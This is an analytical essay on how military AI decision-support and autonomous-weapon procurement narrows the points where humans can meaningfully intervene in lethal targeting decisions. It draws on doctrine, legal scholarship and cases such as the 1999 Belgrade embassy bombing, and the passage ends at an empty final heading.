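# How military AI procurement narrows the points where humans can intervene in lethal decisions

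## How decisions to use force are made, and where AI enters

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, decide what weapon or other means to use, and judge the result. They now buy artificial intelligence (AI) for many parts of this work. Software finds vehicles in drone footage, ranks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them, while a person formally makes the final decision.

A person may approve every strike and still have lost most chances to change it, because earlier steps have already determined which objects anyone noticed, which of them counted as hostile and which options appeared on the screen. Procurement, or acquisition, is the process by which armed forces define a need, choose a supplier, and contract for, test, accept and update a system. A force can operate only what it has already specified and bought, so the buyer's choices are largely fixed by the time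 an operator uses the system.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces set out their targeting procedures in doctrine, which differs in detail between countries. American doctrine has six phases. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide*, a course text, lists the first four as the end state and commander's objectives, target development and prioritization, capabilities analysis, and the commander's decision. The last two are execution and assessment. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into four phases and add that in practice the phases overlap, repeat and run in both directions.

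The targeting cycle starts when a commander sets an objective. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, authority comes from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, and control passes as far down the hierarchy as is reasonable. The commander's plan states what effects the force should produce, which kinds of target matter most and what nobody may hit. *JP 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 targeting doctrine, calls for staffs to work from the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets".

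Intelligence staff then look for people, places and objects whose loss would serve the objective, using imagery, intercepted communications and human sources. NATO asks for a basic record of each one: its identification, location, function, significance and description. National forces and subordinate commands submit these candidates to a list of entities that nobody has yet validated. Each submission is a target nomination, meaning a proposal, by a person or a machine, to consider something for attack. (NATO itself keeps the word for a later list, which draws on validated targets.)

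Someone has to check a candidate before it becomes a valid target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, splits the legal duty of verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and linking these findings to the actual person or object under attack. People and machines can divide these tasks in different ways. Sari argues that the duty lasts until a person or machine has identified that particular person or object, so nobody can fully discharge it by activating a weapon.

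Planners next choose a means of attack, which includes calculating what a given weapon would do to the target. They also estimate collateral damage, the casualties and destruction that the attack might cause inadvertently. Depending on this estimate, the decision can pass to someone more senior. In the US system, a target with a high probability of collateral damage, or with serious diplomatic repercussions, may count as "sensitive". An attack on a sensitive target needs approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

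Legal advisers assess whether the attack would be lawful. Under NATO doctrine, calling something a "target" does not establish that attacking it is lawful, so a legal assessment must come before any engagement. The assessment covers military necessity, distinction (attacking only combatants and military objectives), proportionality (expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military gain) and precautions to spare civilians. The commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the strike, and a crew or operator carries it out if approved. Analysts assess the result, which can lead to the target going through the cycle again. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that it may take days, weeks or months to learn whether a strike had the effect the commander wanted.

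The military's manual illustrates the sequence with an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. A task force had given one target priority for a lethal strike. An intelligence manager assigned intercepts, human sources and imagery to follow it, and analysts found a pattern that the force could exploit. Other teams used radio broadcasts to tell friendly civilians to stay away. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, imagery staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. According to the assessment, eight enemy were killed. A drone then spotted about 25 fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and planners used the sighting to prepare further attacks. The military chose this case for its own manual, so it presumably shows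 the procedure at its most orderly. Even so, many people worked on the target before anyone fired, and at several of those steps someone could have removed it from consideration.

Some targets involve fewer people. Doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which plans attacks in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets during the current operation in a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Mobile missile launchers are typical dynamic targets, because a force may know they exist but not where they are. For the most urgent dynamic targets, which the manual calls time-sensitive targets, the joint force commander makes part of the decision beforehand by naming the targets and accepting a higher risk in attacking them. NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence.

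### Decision support and two kinds of weapon

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers people assessments, target nominations or courses of action, but does not itself apply force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, which an officer could check by hand. Machine-learning systems instead derive patterns from large amounts of data. They can recognise a tank in an image although nobody wrote a rule for tanks, and it is often hard to trace how they reached that label.

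Such systems can describe a situation, for example by flagging relevant footage. They can also forecast events, such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, including nominating a target. Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in setting a campaign's goals as more aspiration than fact for now. Reported uses begin in the next phase, when software can build a target list by finding people whose daily patterns of behaviour correlate with those of existing suspects. During a mission, software can track a target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given location. After a strike, software can help assess the damage. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US combatant commands around the world have adopted, according to Georgetown University's CSET.

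Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "decision support" but warn that the word "support" presumes that the software strengthens the human role. They found many instances where the software appeared to weaken it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, a semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that a human has already selected, while an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further human action. The latter counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it, according to the full definition reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

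The same object-recognition software can serve in decision support, semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. In decision support, a program trained to recognise tanks in video draws a box around a vehicle in a drone's feed, and an analyst at a headquarters decides whether to nominate that vehicle as a target. In a semi-autonomous munition, the program can hold the weapon on the one tank that an operator picked out, even after jamming cuts the radio link. In an autonomous munition, the operator sends the weapon to search an area and strike whichever tank the program recognises. The code and its error rate on a given image may be identical in all three. If the program labels a farm tractor a tank, the error is harmless in decision support unless a person believes the label and acts on it, while an autonomous munition attacks the tractor unless something prevents it.

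Real weapons can fall near the boundaries between these categories. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons with "last-mile autonomy", which can continue to the target and hit it if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, perhaps with the help of a stored library of permitted targets. Whether such a weapon is carrying out the operator's choice or making its own depends on what the software does if the chosen tank disappears behind a barn and a different one comes out. The category of the American Patriot air-defence missile depends on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in manual mode the operator decides whether to engage, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages independently.

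### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the same distinctions by the person's role. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that "the loop" generally means a decision-making process. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the system and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system needs neither approval nor supervision. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, applies these terms to the Pentagon's categories, with a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for fully autonomous weapons.

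Having a human "in the loop" does not establish when that person decides or how closely they examine the target. The Congressional Research Service counts "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, and therefore as having a human in the loop, although the person's part ends with selecting the target and launching. The phrase can thus mean approval just before impact or a choice made some time earlier. Decision-support software cannot fire anything, so a person is in the loop by definition, whether they spent a day studying the target or pressed a key next to a recommendation. American policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement, although officials often cite one.

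### The dispute over definitions

Lawyers and defence analysts disagree about where these lines fall. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article for the legal forum Just Security, Tan (2026) defends the basic scheme. Tan argues that the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who makes the judgment about the target, and that much of the trouble comes from people who conflate the terms. Tan therefore thinks the definitions need updating rather than replacing.

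The confusion has had practical effects. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn trace part of this year's public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of AI to a difference in terms. Anthropic referred to "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon's term is "autonomous weapon systems". The official term is very broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists automatic point defences and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, among the weapons that an expansive definition already covers. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous.

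They are firmer about targeting software, which they do not regard as a weapon system at all. It works at an earlier stage, and people then decide whether to pass its proposals to those who operate the weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes the opposite view. It argues that the Pentagon's definition concerns what a system does, not what it consists of, so software that fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and directs drones should count as much as the drone does. Bondar and Mande want the United States to move faster towards autonomy, so they are not arguing for restraint. Their argument is persuasive for software that commands weapons by itself, but their proposed definition still covers only an agent that can select and engage "without further intervention by a human operator".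 Software that proposes a target and waits for a person to click would seem to fall outside it, however little that person knows.

International negotiators have left a similar uncertainty. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can contribute to an autonomous engagement. States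 might then have to include them in legal reviews as parts of a weapon. It seems unclear to Sari whether the negotiators intended this.

Wood and colleagues object to the term "AI", arguing that it covers so many military systems that a criticism of one often fails to apply to the next. They describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars and social media posts and lets users ask questions in plain English, and a facial-recognition system from Clearview AI, built on images scraped from the internet. Both process intelligence, but the obvious worry about Clearview's system is that it names the wrong person, while a platform that merges many feeds could hide one bad source in a convincing overall picture. Wood and colleagues want critics and regulators to name the particular system and its task. That would help, but it isn't enough. A critic can name the Patriot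 missile system without saying who decides to fire it, and Wood and colleagues concede that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself.

Much of this argument does not cover decision-support software. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, complain that AI companies' "red lines" set a low bar by concentrating on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, make a similar complaint about the Pentagon, whose Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption, which they consider flawed, that such software preserves human judgment because it only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out.

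## What counts as a point where a human can intervene

Whether decision-support software preserves human judgment depends on what people can still change after the software makes a proposal. An intervention point is a step in a process where a person can still change or stop what happens next. An analyst who can remove a vehicle from a target list is at an intervention point, as is a pilot who can decline to release a bomb, but someone who can only watch the strike on a screen is not. The officer who assesses the damage afterwards is too late to affect that strike, although the assessment may be an intervention point for the next one.

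The definition concerns whether a person could intervene, regardless of how often they do. A commander who approves ninety-nine proposals in a hundred may have examined each one and felt free to refuse it. But a procedure can also reserve a step for someone who is unable to use it, which makes that step an intervention point in name only.

### Five conditions

Scholars have not settled what makes human oversight work, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the field lacks "a common foundational understanding". Their preconditions overlap with those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an overseer needs the power to make a relevant difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the job. A working test for targeting can draw on both papers.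 An intervention point is effective if the person has authority to act, information that the machine did not supply, enough time, a real alternative, and a technical means of changing or stopping the action, and it is nominal if any of these is missing.

Authority is permission to change the outcome. An analyst who may comment on a target nomination but cannot remove it lacks this authority. Sterz and colleagues point out that even people with formal permission to override a system may let a bad output stand if they must file a report after every override, because they doubt that they could explain themselves.

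The person also has to know enough to tell a sound proposal from an unsound one. Sterz and colleagues do not ask for perfect knowledge, and Gaube and colleagues list disagreement with a valid outside benchmark among the useful warning signs. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the AIV and the CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law, accept that a pilot may fire at an aircraft they cannot see if the instruments tell them enough. Requiring some information that the machine did not supply is stricter than this, but someone who sees only the system's own label, score and picture can judge whether a proposal is coherent and cannot find out whether it is true. A second radar or a separate drone feed would meet the requirement, because either could contradict the system under review.

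The time a person needs to intervene depends on what they have to check. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and a split second may be too short even to press the override button.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of their effect. In this experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds each time to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action left felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject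 all the actions, but participants did so in fewer than one in fifty decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. The participants were novices, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which is only indirect evidence about what they could have prevented. Refusing a strike is also a better option than rejecting every action was in the experiment, because it prevents that strike unless the system passes the target to another approver.

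The last condition is a control that works. A stop button may be broken, and an order to abort needs a radio link that reaches the munition. In decision-support systems, the human needs to be able to hold or delete a target nomination before it goes to the next stage.

The five conditions leave out self-control and fitting intentions because those describe the person rather than the step. The conditions establish only that an officer has an effective opportunity to intervene. An officer can still waste it through exhaustion, indifference or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking).

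### Hard cases

The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published a scenario this year in which a coalition partner's software recommends a target at 2.47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. An intelligence cell whose members the officer in charge has never met has spent sixteen hours building up the target's pattern of life. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to give advice. The officer clearly has the authority to refuse and a radio to do it with. The officer also has time to ask the partner's intelligence staff one question. Their answer would come from outside the software, but they belong to the organisation that compiled the file, so it probably wouldn't expose a mistake in the file. The officer's review could stop the strike if someone on the radio happens to know of a gross error, but it offers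 very little protection against a mistaken identity.

A few seconds can be enough to intervene when the danger is visible. Sterz and colleagues imagine an overseer who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as effective oversight. Nobody can see at a glance that a name on a list belongs to the wrong man. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described the mass use of AI-derived target lists in Gaza. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers who spent as little as twenty seconds on an approval, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. The Israeli military called the published figures "baseless in fact". If the accounts are right, the check could catch a person who didn't fit the demographic but could not establish whether someone was a fighter.

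A supervisor who has a stop button but no independent sensor has both the authority and the technical means to intervene. But if the screen shows only what the weapon's own software has detected and labelled, a tractor mislabelled as a tank will look like a tank. The supervisor may still know that a friendly convoy is due on the road, that a ceasefire has begun, or that the weapon is firing far more often than anyone expected. The button therefore passes the test for some kinds of error but not for misidentification, so it makes little sense to call a system "supervised" without specifying what the supervisor could notice.

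A commander who limits a weapon's area, duration and target type before launch has several advantages over the supervisor. The commander can consult reconnaissance and lawyers, choose a narrower mission or a different weapon, and take an hour to decide. The British organisation Article 36, which the Dutch advisers cite, holds that control declines as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader target criteria and among more objects that could match them. A weapon that looks for a certain shape and infrared signature might attack a school bus that matches them. The commander can exclude roads that buses use but cannot react to a bus that takes a detour after launch. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN negotiators, Roff and Moyes (2016) ask that a person start the process while the information about its context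 is still relevant. On that view, a tight limit on duration both reduces the possible damage and keeps the commander's knowledge from going out of date.

An engineer who sets a confidence threshold affects far more targets and knows less about each of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds every object that scores between the two to the list of nominations. The engineer has time, alternatives and a direct technical means, and may have test results that show how many of the added objects would be false alarms, but often lacks authority. Deciding how many false alarms to accept in exchange for finding more real targets is a military and legal judgment, and an employee of the supplier may have made it without anyone in the force noticing. If the force itself chooses the threshold using the test results, the threshold is an effective intervention point over the rate of error, though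 it gives nobody control over a particular strike.

A lawyer who advises only on the type of mission has a similar problem. The lawyer might confirm that attacks on mobile missile launchers in a certain valley would be lawful, or could advise against the whole mission. The commander may overrule that advice, so the lawyer's authority is indirect at best. More importantly, the lawyer never learns whether a given vehicle is a launcher or who is standing next to it, and so is not at an intervention point for the individual attack. As Sari reads the duty of verification, approving a type of mission cannot discharge it.

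### Three kinds of loss

A step can disappear, as when software sends its detections straight to a munition and an analyst no longer decides which vehicles to nominate. A step can also stay in the procedure but become nominal, as when the analyst has to clear several hundred detections an hour without access to the footage. Or the judgment can move earlier, to planning or design. For example, a commander might decide before the mission that the munition may attack tanks on one stretch of road, and nobody then reviews each tank.

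When an intervention point disappears, people lose a chance to change the outcome. That loss may be justified, for example when a ship has to defend itself against missiles that arrive faster than its crew can react. A nominal step loses the same chance but hides the loss, because the procedure still shows a person at that step. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental". Gaube and colleagues worry more about the overseer, who can end up responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

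When judgment moves to an earlier step, somebody still exercises it, perhaps with more time and better advice than an operator would have had. There is a serious argument that design is the best place for control. The Dutch advisers likewise say that using an autonomous weapon shifts accountability, mainly to the commander who decides to deploy it, and deny that this leaves a gap. But something is lost if no identifiable person made the earlier choice, for instance because the force accepted a supplier's default setting, or if the right choice depends on something nobody can know in advance, such as whether a family will be in the car. The advisers themselves conclude that the weapon should be used with more restraint when there is a long interval between activation and attack.

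### The "Losing the Loop" levels

The National Defense University, the US military's graduate university, published two short articles on this movement of judgment in April 2026. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how software that begins as an analytical tool comes to filter information and rank options before a person sees them. The person turns from a decision-maker into a supervisor, and authority spreads among designers, commanders and operators. Annett and Giordano also warn that if a force assesses the results of its attacks with the same data systems that proposed them, it may infer success from the model instead of observing it, and the assessment can then reinforce an early error.

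Their second article grades systems by level:

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the outputs | Interpret and validate outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Holds primary authority but relies on the system | Fewer options in view, early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
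| 3. Supervisory | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within limits | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Use fixed intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Exercises authority in design and authorisation | Responsibility spread across the system's life | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Unclear attribution, escalation, loss of command clarity | Validate before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

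Decision support falls mostly in the first two levels. Identifying a risk at these levels is useful because a person at level 2 still holds primary authority, and a conventional description of the system would show no problem. Levels 4 and 5 correspond to judgment that has moved to an earlier stage.

The scale is less reliable as a measure of how much control remains, because it grades whole systems, while the five conditions vary from step to step. An officer with twenty seconds and a level 2 tool may have less influence over who dies than a commander who sends a level 4 weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Annett and Giordano partly concede this when they write that risk rises because human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They present no data that would test the levels. They also define meaningful involvement loosely, as the ability to "understand,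 allow, challenge, and/or override" outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over design. Read literally, this definition would count someone as meaningfully involved even if they could only allow an output.

### Meaningful human control and the wider loop

Most of the older literature uses the term "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation Article 36 with making it central to the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Roff and Moyes derive the idea from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is widely considered unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity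 or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. This second premise, which predates current targeting software by years, describes an intervention point that is only nominal.

Roff and Moyes's elements of control largely match the five conditions: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. But they allow another system or process, as well as a human, to make the timely intervention. This difference matters for buyers because an automatic cut-off may well save lives, but it is not an intervention point unless a person can operate it. Roff and Moyes also insist that control during an attack depends on what happened beforehand, in design, development, acquisition and training.

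Writers on this subject disagree mainly about how early a human decision can come and still count as control. The Dutch advisers distinguish a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a target, from a wider loop that covers the whole targeting cycle. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody is in the narrow loop, but people in the wider loop have already set the objective, defined the permitted targets and decided to deploy the weapon. The advisers want to judge human control over that entire process.

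Almost any weapon meets this standard, because someone always orders its use. The advisers themselves said people would drop out of the wider loop only if a weapon could adapt by itself and attack targets that nobody had programmed or anticipated, and in 2015 they thought such weapons unlikely for decades. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the GroenLinks party objected to the government settling for control "in the wider loop". The advisers also set more demanding requirements, including informed decisions, sufficient knowledge of target, weapon and context, and realistic testing. These requirements are the real constraint, and a force could fail them even with a person at every stage. In a 2021 update, the two bodies called on the Netherlands to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

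The best evidence for looking beyond the operator comes from ordinary bombing. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, follows an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the coordinates, the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any stage. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people and that searching for one "ultimate decision" misunderstands how armed forces work. Ekelhof's longer article, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), draws partly on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and estimates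 that intelligence personnel perform some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) builds on the same observation and proposes replacing "control" with "command", because a chain of decisions leads up to any deployment. But the F-16 case is reassuring only if analysts and lawyers examined the unseen compound before the pilot bombed it. Where software has nominated the target and staff have approved it in seconds, the pilot is relying on checks that may not have taken place, although the cockpit procedure is the same. Distributed control is therefore a reason to examine the earlier steps more closely, since a step carried out in name only undermines every later step that relies on it.

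Governments have not agreed on the standard. According to The Cove, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a UN conference in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

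### Whether a decision has points at all

A more basic objection is that a military decision has no discrete points to protect. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* argues that decisions are the outputs of processes, and that treating them as single events hides how AI affects them. It compares this to cooking, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dish, whoever eats it. Much of the human control may already be gone by the time a commander chooses. Bode makes the related argument that agency, the capacity to choose and act, lies in the interaction between people and machines, so one cannot neatly assign a judgment to either.

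Both are right about how judgments form. But an intervention point is any point where a person could still change the result, whether or not the decision forms there, and armed forces create such points deliberately. E-International Relations itself describes the "decision points" in US Army doctrine, moments in an operation when the staff expect the commander to make a key decision, with the possible courses of action listed beforehand. Targeting has comparable steps, such as adding a name to a list, signing an approval or releasing a weapon. Because these steps are distinct, an observer can time them and record what was on the screen, and a buyer can write them into a contract.

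The objection does show why counting steps is not enough. Suppose a supplier updates a model so that it ranks a certain kind of vehicle higher. Every officer who uses the system now sees a different list, but the same people give the same number of approvals and press the same buttons. A diagram of the procedure would not show the change. An officer with a separate source of information might notice that the list had become worse.

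## How decision support shapes the choice before a person sees it

An update that reorders a target list affects an officer's decision before the officer opens the list. In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support software in general structures the "decision space", the set of targets and options from which a person can choose, before the person enters it. They expect the scope of human oversight to narrow further as the systems become more capable.

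Psychological factors, including automation bias and the gradual loss of skill, cause part of the effect. But much of it would occur even if every officer were alert and sceptical, because it comes from what the software leaves out, how it combines tasks and how fast it works.

### What reaches the screen

Drones and satellites collect more imagery than analysts can watch, so a force has to discard most of it. Suppose software monitors ten drone feeds and forwards only the clips in which it detects military vehicles. An analyst can reject a forwarded clip as a false alarm but cannot recover one that the software wrongly left out, because the other clips never arrive. One of them might show children entering the house beside the vehicles. Everyone who handles the target afterwards would lack that fact and have no particular reason to ask for it. This can happen without a malfunction, since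 the designers asked for vehicles and the software found them. Blanchard and Bruun likewise point out that misleading output may result from a design choice rather than human error.

An officer can scroll down a ranked list to see options that a filter would have removed, but the list may be too long to read in full. In August 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 2, in which software teams built tools to match weapons to targets. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 solutions per problem, and a planner who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem. Most planners would look at only the top few, so the ranking formula would largely determine what they chose.

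Such a formula can mislead people even if every entry on the list is accurate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns in training to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above more valuable ones. The wording of an entry matters too, and Wood and colleagues count framing effects among the basic problems of decision support. A screen could describe the same strike as having a 92 per cent chance of harming no civilians or an 8 per cent chance of harming at least one.

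Software can also merge several judgments that different people used to make. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes MASH, a US experiment in May 2026 that chained together three tools from different developers. One identified and categorised objects, another matched them with available weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Earlier experiments in the series had focused on single functions. When separate officers do this work, each handover lets the receiving officer ask why the previous one considered the object hostile. A chained workflow can remove these handovers. If, for illustration, each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the final plan could not tell which tool had failed. The colonel in charge of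 the programme wants computers to work through every possible effect so that staff can present commanders with a "menu of decisions".

### When a second check repeats the first

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) explained the error to a committee of Congress. An intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address and estimated its coordinates with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. The officer picked a building some 300 metres from the right one.

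CIA officials then considered the nomination at three meetings without discussing how the officer had located the building. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called "a circular process". The collateral damage assessment found no sensitive site nearby because every database still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Some American officials knew it had moved, but nobody consulted them.

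People did all of this without AI, so the case isn't evidence that software makes such errors more common. It does show that several checks may catch no more errors than one. In another invented example, if three reviewers each independently miss one error in five, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 cases. But if they all consult the same wrong record, the second and third reviewers are unlikely to catch an error the first one missed.

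Decision support makes this dependence easy to build in, because one platform can nominate the target, estimate the collateral damage and display the evidence for both, all from the same data. Militaries have good reasons to want such a platform. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes staffs that keep target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides, which are almost impossible to keep up to date. A planner with an old copy might bomb a building that has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared source would prevent that mistake, but if an entry in it were wrong, everyone would be working from the same error.

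### Less time and more targets

American air planners normally work on a 72-hour cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide it into 12 hours for setting objectives, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and 6 for writing the orders, with some overlap. They estimate that with software, allocating aircraft could take perhaps a few hours instead of 12 to 18, and writing orders could take only as long as reviewing and approving them. Commanders have long wanted faster planning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two writers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days for strikes on targets that had suddenly become urgent.

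A slow process also gives people time to raise doubts. In the Belgrade case, an intelligence officer who had nothing to do with the target heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing and found supporting evidence that evening, but then left for a training course and did not manage to pass it on. By the time the officer called again, the aircraft was on its way. In a one-hour cycle, the officer would probably never have heard of the nomination. But speed can also prevent errors, since a three-day-old target file may describe a building whose occupants have since left.

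Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent shortages of time from those an organisation induces. A nuclear attack involves an inherent shortage, because a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch and no procedure can lengthen that. Even there, they doubt that faster detection would give leaders more time to think, because somebody would have to verify the alarm, which could use up the time saved. An induced shortage arises when commanders expect people to keep up with the machine, as reportedly happened in Gaza. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a similar concern from a hearing in Washington in September. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that deliberation shrinks when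 an armed force comes to associate success with the speed and scale of its targeting.

Volume is a separate problem, because a force could keep its three-day cycle and still put 25 times as many targets through it. In a hypothetical review team, three people who each work eight hours a day have 1,440 minutes between them. They can spend 36 minutes on each nomination if they receive 40 a day, but only about 86 seconds if they receive 1,000. The force would need 75 reviewers to spend 36 minutes on each of those 1,000 nominations.

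When reviewers receive more nominations, they miss more errors even if haste does not make them less accurate. Suppose that 5 per cent of nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch four in five of those errors, whether they review 40 nominations a day or 1,000. On average, they would miss fewer than one error a day with 40 nominations and ten with 1,000. The team could instead examine the 40 highest-ranked nominations properly and leave the other 960, but then the ranking would determine which targets a person reviews.

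These calculations show what a given staff could do, not how any army has behaved. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target from the Lavender system were probably wrong.

Other units then start to plan around the new speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that artillery units that find and engage targets faster will run out of ammunition faster unless resupply speeds up. They propose that Maven keep a continuously updated draft ammunition order, based partly on the targets in the system, including some that staff are still developing. This is sensible logistics, but it could commit trucks and supply routes to targets that nobody has finished checking. A reviewer would still have the authority to take another hour, but doing so would hold up a convoy as well as a strike. Air operations have the same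 difficulty because each strike aircraft may depend on particular tankers and escorts, so one late change can affect the whole plan.

Going back to the slower process may also become impossible. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to see such efficiencies elsewhere, but they warn that leaders may cut people and time too far and leave the force less able to cope when the software fails.

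### One nomination, two processes

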